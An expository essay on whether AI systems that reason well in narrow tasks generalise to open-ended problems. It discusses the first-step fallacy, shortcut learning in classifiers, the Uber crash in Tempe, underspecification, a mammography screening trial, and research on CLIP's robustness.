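# Do AI Systems That Reason Well in Narrow Tasks Generalise to the Wider Problems People Face?

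## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), generalisation is a system's ability to perform well on cases it did not learn from. The term covers a range of abilities, from labelling another photograph of a familiar kind to handling whatever problems come up in a working life. AI systems are now extremely good at reasoning tasks that have a clear question and a checkable answer. They have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems in mathematics. Researchers disagree about what this implies for problems where nobody has written the question down, such as whether to take a job, how to run a shop, or what to do about a patient whose symptoms fit no known diagnosis.

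The optimistic inference has three steps:

1. The system reasons well on set tasks.
2. So it has a general ability to reason.
3. So it will decide well in problems that nobody specified in advance.

Each step can fail separately. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the system had to reason to get it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. This is probably because the training data contained the earlier problems.

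Even if an AI system really does reason in a narrow task, that ability may not carry over to other tasks. Skill at one thing is a fair guide to a person's skill at similar things, but it has been a much poorer guide for AI systems. The Yale Review gives a school problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The size of those five doesn't affect the count, yet all the models that researchers at Apple tested did substantially worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail like this. Models have improved a great deal since, so the example shows how reasoning can fail to carry over, but not how often that happens today.

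Deciding well also takes more than reasoning well, because someone has to judge how much evidence is enough and when to hold off. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, so comparing them alone would have missed a difference in how people and models handled thin or mixed evidence. People frequently lowered their confidence or declined to commit, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input made the uncertainty explicit.

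### Classifiers, language models and transfer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. For example, one might sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Engineers collect photographs that doctors have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write the rules. The training distribution is the range of cases those photographs came from, together with how often each kind occurs. Here it reflects which clinics and cameras the photographs came from and what share of the lesions were malignant. A case that differs from these is out of distribution, such as a picture that a patient takes at home in bad light, or a picture of a coffee stain. The classifier would still label the coffee stain benign or malignant, because it has no other labels. It is a narrow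 system, which means that its makers built and trained it for a single task.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained on a different task, predicting the next word of a text. Given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (GPT-3 had about 175 billion) to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Further training on conversations, and on human raters' preferences between competing answers, turns the predictor into an assistant. The result is a general-purpose model, meaning a single model that can be used for many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each.

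Since 2024 developers have added a stage called reasoning training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model writes out many attempts at, say, an equation. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the algorithm makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely in future. This suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Developers cannot train reasoning about wider problems as directly, because the answers are harder to check. No program can tell whether somebody was right to take a job, at least not for several years.

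Whether training on one side of that line helps on the other is a question about transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training or practice on another. For example, transfer occurs if practising algebra makes a model better at finding the flaw in a contract. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the field's vocabulary obscures how important transfer is. When people have learned something, we expect them to be able to use it in new contexts. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) points out that machine learning has an entire subfield, called transfer learning, devoted to getting machines to do the same, and that the problem was still open when she wrote.

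### How many tasks, how well, and how learned

Breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), a magazine article on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), illustrates the difference with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user could put into words. AGI has several rival definitions, and whether OpenAI was right to suggest in September 2026 that it may have arrived depends heavily on which one is used. The term is confusing partly because many people now take "general" to mean "superhuman", which confuses breadth with level.

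Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, keep the two apart. Their framework, which Google DeepMind presented as "Levels of AGI", grades level by comparison with adults who already have the skill in question, so that only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. A general system earns a grade by reaching it on most tasks, and it may do far better on a few. They filled in the grid in September 2023:

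| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None yet |
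| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

The last column is old, and general-purpose models have reached higher levels since. But the narrow column already had an entry at every level, which still shows that a system can reach any level on one task without gaining any breadth.

Two columns may be too few to describe how general a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the tasks a system has mastered. They seem to be right, because a model that could do any office job but no laboratory work would not fit well in either column.

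Another distinction is between being able to do a task and being able to learn it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by which of these abilities they require. Having one doesn't imply having the other. A two-year-old can do almost no paid work but can learn a great deal, whereas a program might have ten thousand skills and be unable to learn another. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning, partly because learning can be measured naturally by how fast a system picks up a new task, while measuring what a system can do requires an ever-longer list of tests. Morris and colleagues require both abilities, since their "general" column includes being able to learn new skills.

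Language models make it harder to separate skill from the ability to learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) gives the example of asking a model for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut". The word is unfamiliar, so the model has to rely on the definition in the request. This is in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. It is real learning, but the model's parameters don't change, so the new skill is lost when the conversation ends unless software around the model stores some record of it. For problems that nobody specified in advance, the ability to learn matters more than existing skill, because no developer could have given the system all the right skills.

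### The first-step fallacy

People have objected to the optimistic inference for nearly as long as the field has existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected such episodes, but he objected more to the direction of the work than to its pace.

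*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) divided intelligent activity into four areas: rote association, such as looking words up in a mechanical dictionary; simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses; complex formal problems, such as chess; and non-formal activity, such as riddles, natural language and everyday action in situations without definite rules. Programs had done well in the first two. Dreyfus thought the areas were discontinuous, whereas researchers assumed that all intelligent behaviour lay on one continuum, so that success in any area was progress towards the whole. He compared the researchers to a man inching up the last branches of a tree, hypnotised by the moon.

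Two of those researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had written that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable obstacle to reaching human intelligence. Dreyfus answered that an alchemist could have said the same about the philosopher's stone.

The name "first-step fallacy" came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. Researchers in that field had solved a great many problems in the first year and concluded that a working system was close, but those were the easy problems, and their output was still very far from good translation. Their mistake was about level, because doing a task a little is no guide to how soon one will do it well. Dreyfus's objection is a little different and concerns breadth. However well a program plays chess, its play is not evidence of everyday judgement unless there is some separate reason to think that the one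 leads to the other.

In 2021 Mitchell restated the objection, listing the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She found that enthusiasts still described AI systems as first steps, as they had with Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. She also repeated a remark by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She argued that the recurring obstacle for such forecasts is machines' lack of common sense.

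Dreyfus was wrong to think that digital computers could make only slight headway in complex formal problems and none in non-formal ones. They now beat everyone at chess and hold conversations in ordinary language. But he was still right on the logical point that success in a narrow task doesn't show how far a system is from handling wider problems. Chess is the best evidence for this, because Deep Blue reached the top of the game and could do nothing else. The objection is weaker than its admirers sometimes suggest, though, since not knowing the distance is no reason to think it is large.

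The usual reply is that language models are different. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue only played chess. The engineers of both systems knew the task from the start. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models perform competently on tasks that nobody trained them for. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that every earlier AI "was trained for a particular purpose", and that language models were too, but their training turned out to open up a vast range of other uses.

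This changes what we can infer from a success. If a chess program plays well, the natural explanation is the work its engineers put into chess. But something with wider application must be responsible when a text predictor carries out a task that nobody prepared it for.

The reply holds only to the extent that the models were not built for the task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that developers who train a model to pass a professional exam often tune it narrowly to the exam's types of question, and that the models of 2023 were not qualified lawyers or doctors even though they could pass the tests. Since then, developers have used reasoning training to build models for mathematics and code. An olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence of generality than it looks, and a sensible answer to an odd request that the developers never anticipated may be stronger evidence, even though it is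 less impressive.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise the deeper objection that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen. Few people would say the pigeons reasoned flexibly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already argued that if a test is good enough, passing it should settle the matter, however the system works inside. The pigeon example seems to support the critics less than they intended, since any second task would have exposed the pigeons' limits. It does support calls for tests that vary the task as well as the pictures.

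Most of what remains is a question of evidence and depends on three claims. First, defenders of general-purpose models say these models cope with unexpected situations in which classifiers fail. If they don't, the reply to Dreyfus is much weaker. Second, Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that humans are narrow too, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disputes. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a machine could fall well short of true generality and still match people across the range of problems they face. Third, decision quality is said to be the most important evidence, ahead of scores on reasoning tests. Decision quality means how well choices serve the chooser's goals, given what the chooser could have known at the time. Researchers judge it by whether a system's choices are consistent with one another, by whether its stated confidence matches how often it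 is right, or simply by outcomes.

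## Why special-purpose classifiers fail in unexpected situations

Classifiers fail in unexpected situations mainly because training keeps whatever rule gets the labelled examples right, and usually several different rules would. The rule a classifier learns may be very different from the one its engineers intended, and often nobody finds out until it meets a different kind of case. Language models also learn by reducing average error over examples, so they may share this problem to the extent that it comes from the training method rather than from narrow training data.

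### How training produces shortcuts

Engineers begin with n labelled examples. Let x₁ be the first input, say a photograph, let y₁ be its correct label, and let f be the classifier, so that f(x₁) is its output for that photograph. A loss function L measures how wrong each output is. Training adjusts f to make the average loss as small as possible:

average training error = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

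In the simplest case, L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of mistakes.

This formula includes only the examples that were collected, and rare ones hardly affect its value. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on a beach, getting every such photograph wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to a classifier's error. The formula also doesn't account for why a label is right, so a cow's outline and the grass under its feet count as equally good evidence if they predict the label equally well. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the result as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

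One example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, trained on photographs in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Suppose that a rule based on the background (grass means cow, sand means camel) is right for 95% of these photographs, while a rule based on the animal's outline is right for 90%, because some of the animals are far away or half hidden. Training then favours the background rule because it makes half as many mistakes.

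Using both cues doesn't necessarily make a classifier more accurate than following the background alone. Suppose the two animals are equally common and the two rules err independently. Then the rules disagree on 14% of the photographs, and the background is right in about two-thirds of those, so the classifier makes the fewest mistakes by following the background every time. Now suppose the link between animal and background is reversed, with cows on beaches and camels in green parks. The classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, while the shape rule is still right 90% of the time.

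Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network to sort images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They deliberately gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so that going by the digit's shape would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one batch of training images and 90% in another. After ordinary training, the network was right for 87.4% of the training images. In the test images, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and the network was right for 17.1% of them, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that saw the same images in grey was right for about 73% of both the training and test images.

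Colour was a shortcut feature here, meaning a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why ordinary testing doesn't expose such cues. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. Shape, size (the moons were smaller) and position each separated the stars from the moons, and the network learned to use position. Engineers normally test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the same collection. Those examples had the same pattern, so the network passed. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

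This is a serious problem for the first step of the optimistic inference, which is to conclude from a high score that a system has a real ability. The problem isn't limited to machines. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour in a maze, until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

Arjovsky and colleagues propose that engineers keep data from different sources apart and penalise the system for using any feature whose relation to the label changes from one source to the next. On the coloured digits, this raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, while training accuracy dropped to 70.8%. But the method depends on the shortcut varying across the training sources, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, emphasises. If cows stand on grass equally often in every source, there is no difference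 to detect. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reports that ordinary error minimisation was still the best available method on many out-of-distribution problems.

### Beaches, hospitals and kitchens

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

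To measure the effect properly, the researchers used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger. They trained classifiers on pictures from some places in the American Southwest, then tested them both there and at new places in the same region with the same species. The classifiers mislabelled 19% of images from familiar places and 41% from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate still more than doubled at new places. Lighting and camera type also differed between places, so the background was probably only part of the problem.

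The best evidence that a shortcut can inflate a test score comes from a hospital study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

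A pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the first figure overstated how well it detected pneumonia within each source, where its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital was a very good way to guess the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to recognise, as a separate network identified NIH images correctly 99.95% of the time, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

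Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by experiment. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
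| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the classifier looked at home and the worse it did elsewhere.

Performance at new sites fell significantly in only three of the study's five comparisons, and classifiers trained at a single source did about as well in Indiana as where they were trained. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates for it are rough. The classifier trained on both sources had a higher AUC there (0.815) than either classifier trained on one (0.725 and 0.756). Pooling the data may well have helped, but by much less than the internal score suggested.

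Image classifiers also struggle with household objects photographed in unusual ways. Most online photographs of chairs show them upright, from the front, in a room where one would expect a chair. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph things in their own homes with the room, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. The resulting 50,000 images cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. On the shared kinds, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet, whereas people got about 95% right in a preliminary check. Most of the loss disappeared when Barbu and colleagues counted only the rooms, rotations and angles that suited the classifiers best.

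### Inputs that fit no label

A shortcut leads to the wrong label when a right one exists. Sometimes there is no right one, as with the coffee stain that a skin-lesion classifier has to call benign or malignant. One might hope that the classifier would at least report low confidence, but the usual way of calculating confidence makes this unreliable. The network computes a raw score s for each of its K labels and then converts the scores into confidences:

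confidence in label k = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

The confidences always add up to 100%, even if none of the labels fits. With two labels, a lead of 2 in the raw score gives the higher-scoring label a confidence of 88%, a lead of 4 gives it 98%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data in almost every direction. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score changes linearly. A straight path from an ordinary input eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, one label's lead grows in proportion to the distance, and its confidence approaches 100%. The network's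 confidence is therefore highest for the inputs that least resemble its training data, so setting it to decline when confidence is low won't catch them.

The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily far from the training data, so it doesn't strictly apply to photographs, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. But other researchers had already found that networks can give confident answers to meaningless images. Engineers can reduce the problem by training the network to spread its confidence evenly across the labels when it is shown images of random noise. They can also add an extra label for inputs that fit none of the others. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra label rules out arbitrarily high confidence in the original ones.

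Even then, somebody has to decide what the system should do when it outputs "none of these". A test car belonging to Uber had such a label when it killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

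| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
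| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label were the biggest problem, because the software predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no expected direction of travel, so the software treated them as standing still. A human driver can see something moving steadily across the road and brake without knowing what it is.

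The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. It also waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had introduced because of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The classifier was not the only cause of the crash. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's decisions also contributed, including switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. But the case shows how an unusual input can make a system fail even when it has a label for unknown objects. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

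### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Shortcuts don't explain every failure, because two classifiers with the same design and the same training data often fail in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many classifiers that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Which one the engineers get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

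Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random seed. The resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

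D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions' accuracy varied significantly more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also compared two versions whose stated confidence matched the true rate of disease almost equally well on the four familiar types of camera, and found that the two differed markedly on the fifth. A hospital that had only the test results from the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either version.

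Underspecified training is in some ways a more hopeful problem than a shortcut. In the cow example, a classifier has to give up some accuracy in training to become reliable elsewhere. When training is underspecified, a classifier that works reliably with the new camera may score as well as the others on the standard test. Finding it takes a stress test, which uses deliberately altered or unfamiliar cases. Language models have begun to help people think of the right cases, but any situation that nobody thinks of stays untested.

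Training on a wider range of images seems to help. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier first trained on far more images. It averaged 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice the 25.9% of ResNet-50, although its lead on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only about ten points. Because BiT differed in both size and training data, the comparison can't separate their effects. Engineers trained both systems by minimising average error, which suggests that this method alone doesn't make a system fail on unfamiliar cases. Wider training didn't remove the underspecification, since copies of BiT also varied more on ObjectNet than on the standard test.

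### Where narrow systems work well

Narrow systems can still work well when the cases in use resemble those in training. A shortcut may then keep working, and inputs that fit no label should be rare. Breast screening is close to this situation because clinics take the same few views of each woman and ask the same question every time.

A Swedish trial tested a narrow system under these conditions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, a program sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The program was Transpara,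 according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

Screening with the program detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and reduced the radiologists' workload. The rate of false alarms was the same, with 98.5% of women without cancer getting the all-clear in both groups. The main measure was interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with the program was not appreciably worse.

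The trial is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images, because it followed real patients and counted the cancers that screening missed. It doesn't show how the program would perform with different equipment or a very different population, where the pneumonia classifiers had problems. It also tested the program alongside radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram, so the program never had to handle an unusual image on its own.

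## How general models handle situations nobody planned for

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist could deal with any mammogram the program handled badly, but a car on a freeway often has to respond before anyone can help. Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged because of a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, and Teslas have braked suddenly for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. The image classifiers arguably made no mistake, because the truck really was carrying traffic lights, but nothing else in the software accounted for the lights being cargo.

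General-purpose models can often handle situations nobody planned for. They are less reliable when the input itself looks unfamiliar. They also fail in ways a classifier cannot, because they can act in so many ways.

### What a general-purpose model has that a classifier lacks

A traffic-light classifier learns from labelled pictures of roads, and hardly any of them show a traffic light as cargo. A language model's training text covers trucks, deliveries, roadworks and almost everything else people write about, so the model can learn the relevant facts even if none of the text describes this exact scene.

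The model can also answer in its own words, instead of switching between fixed labels as the Uber car's software did in Tempe. It can answer "a truck transporting a traffic light" even if nobody listed that answer beforehand. It can answer that it doesn't know, although its training may not make that answer likely.

Changing what a classifier does usually means collecting new examples and retraining it. In-context learning lets an engineer redirect a language model with a few examples or a single sentence, such as an instruction to ignore signals that aren't fixed at the roadside. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that this extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. They still consider a system trained on many tasks to be narrow if its engineers chose all of those tasks in advance.

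Finally, a language model can reason before it answers. It might write that the object is a traffic light, that it is moving at the same speed as the truck, that working traffic lights stay in one place, and that this one therefore doesn't control traffic. Because each step is ordinary even in an unusual scene, reasoning can lead to a conclusion that appears nowhere in the training data, although one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong.

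### Does predicting text require knowledge of the world?

Language models get this breadth from a single task, predicting the next word. The usual loss, or measure of error, for one word is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Take the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and when she came back it had". Grammar allows "barked" as well as "melted", so a model that has learned only grammar will have a high loss here. It can do better if it has also learned what heat does to ice cream.

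According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. On this view, predicting text is a single task, like playing chess, but doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that large models can translate between pairs of languages without any example translations between them in the training data.

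The argument also suggests why shortcut features might cause fewer problems in general models. Grass was enough to identify most of the cows in the earlier example, but no single cue is enough to predict much of the text on the internet. Training therefore rewards a model for learning an enormous number of regularities, and many of them are facts about the world.

"Demands" is still too strong, because training rewards knowledge only where it improves the prediction. If a simple cue works for a certain kind of sentence, the model may well learn the cue instead. Models probably had trouble with the five small kiwis because of a cue like this, since nearly every number in a school arithmetic problem matters to the answer.

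Musser's article includes two further objections. One is that language and reasoning are separate in people, since some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but replies that language models have no such clean separation. The other comes from Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. Bach's objection is more serious for unexpected situations, because a model that learns only from vast amounts of text may do badly in a situation the text doesn't cover.

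Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in words, and where the quality of the result can be measured. For many of the wider problems people face, it can't be.

### Robust models or familiar pictures?

Image models provide the best-controlled evidence on whether varied training data prepares a system for unfamiliar cases. Most of this evidence is a few years old, but researchers could control the models' training data, which is much harder with today's largest systems.

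They needed a fair measure first. Models that do better on ordinary test images also tend to do better on unusual ones, so a high score on unusual images may just mean that a model is good overall. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers first plot many ordinary models, showing each one's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on the shifted one, and fit a curve β through the points. For a new model f,

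effective robustness = accuracy of f on shifted data − β(accuracy of f on original data)

For example, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected in nearly the same way. We would expect a model that scores 75% on the original test to score about 63% on the new one. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

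CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to make large gains on this measure. It learned from 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. A user can classify a photograph without training CLIP on the possible labels by writing a caption for each one, such as "a photo of a banana". CLIP then picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's.

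Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, found that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. They then fitted a classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with a drop of 3.8 points on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects at odd angles. Accuracy rose significantly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's procedure, which suggests that specialising in one set of images did not help with shifted images in general.

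In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded that nearly all of CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images. To test whether language contributed, they found the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The captions made the model no more robust. Language helped only indirectly, because captions let engineers use varied images from the web without labelling them.

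Researchers had designed the shifted test sets to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, but a model trained on much of the web might already have seen similar pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that other researchers had used to train their own version of CLIP. They found near-copies of about 3% of the drawings in a standard test of sketches.

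Researchers removed 8.3 million images from the model's training data, all of which resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would have got about 14%, so the retrained model still had a lead of about 31 points, which is called its effective robustness. Near-copies of the test sketches clearly didn't explain most of the original model's lead.

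A year later, some of the same researchers challenged their own result. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, pointed out that removing near-copies of the test drawings had left around 11 million other drawings, paintings and similar images in the training data. A model that has seen millions of sketches is not facing an unfamiliar style, even if it has never seen a sketch of this particular dog. They trained a program to separate photographs from drawings and other artwork, then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million images:

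| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and other artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on artwork fell by more than half when the training data contained no artwork. The relative loss was about the same for collections of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to fix the loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

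That conclusion is right about drawings but too broad. The model trained only on photographs was as robust on unusual photographs, including those in ObjectNet, as the one trained on everything. Photographs also helped somewhat with drawings, since models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. But nobody removed the oddly angled photographs from the training data, so CLIP's success on ObjectNet may also depend on having seen similar images.

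*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that CLIP needs varied styles in training before it can handle a new one, but that it can still fail on new combinations of a known style and a known object, sometimes by more than it does on an entirely new style. Variety doesn't protect against every kind of change either. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, found CLIP much less robust than ordinary ImageNet models to artificial alterations of the image.

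When predicting how a model will handle a case that really is new, it matters whether the model generalises or has simply seen something similar. The CLIP experiments suggest that performance on new cases could be much worse than the usual tests indicate. The distinction may not matter to someone who just wants a working system, because a larger training set leaves fewer unfamiliar cases either way.

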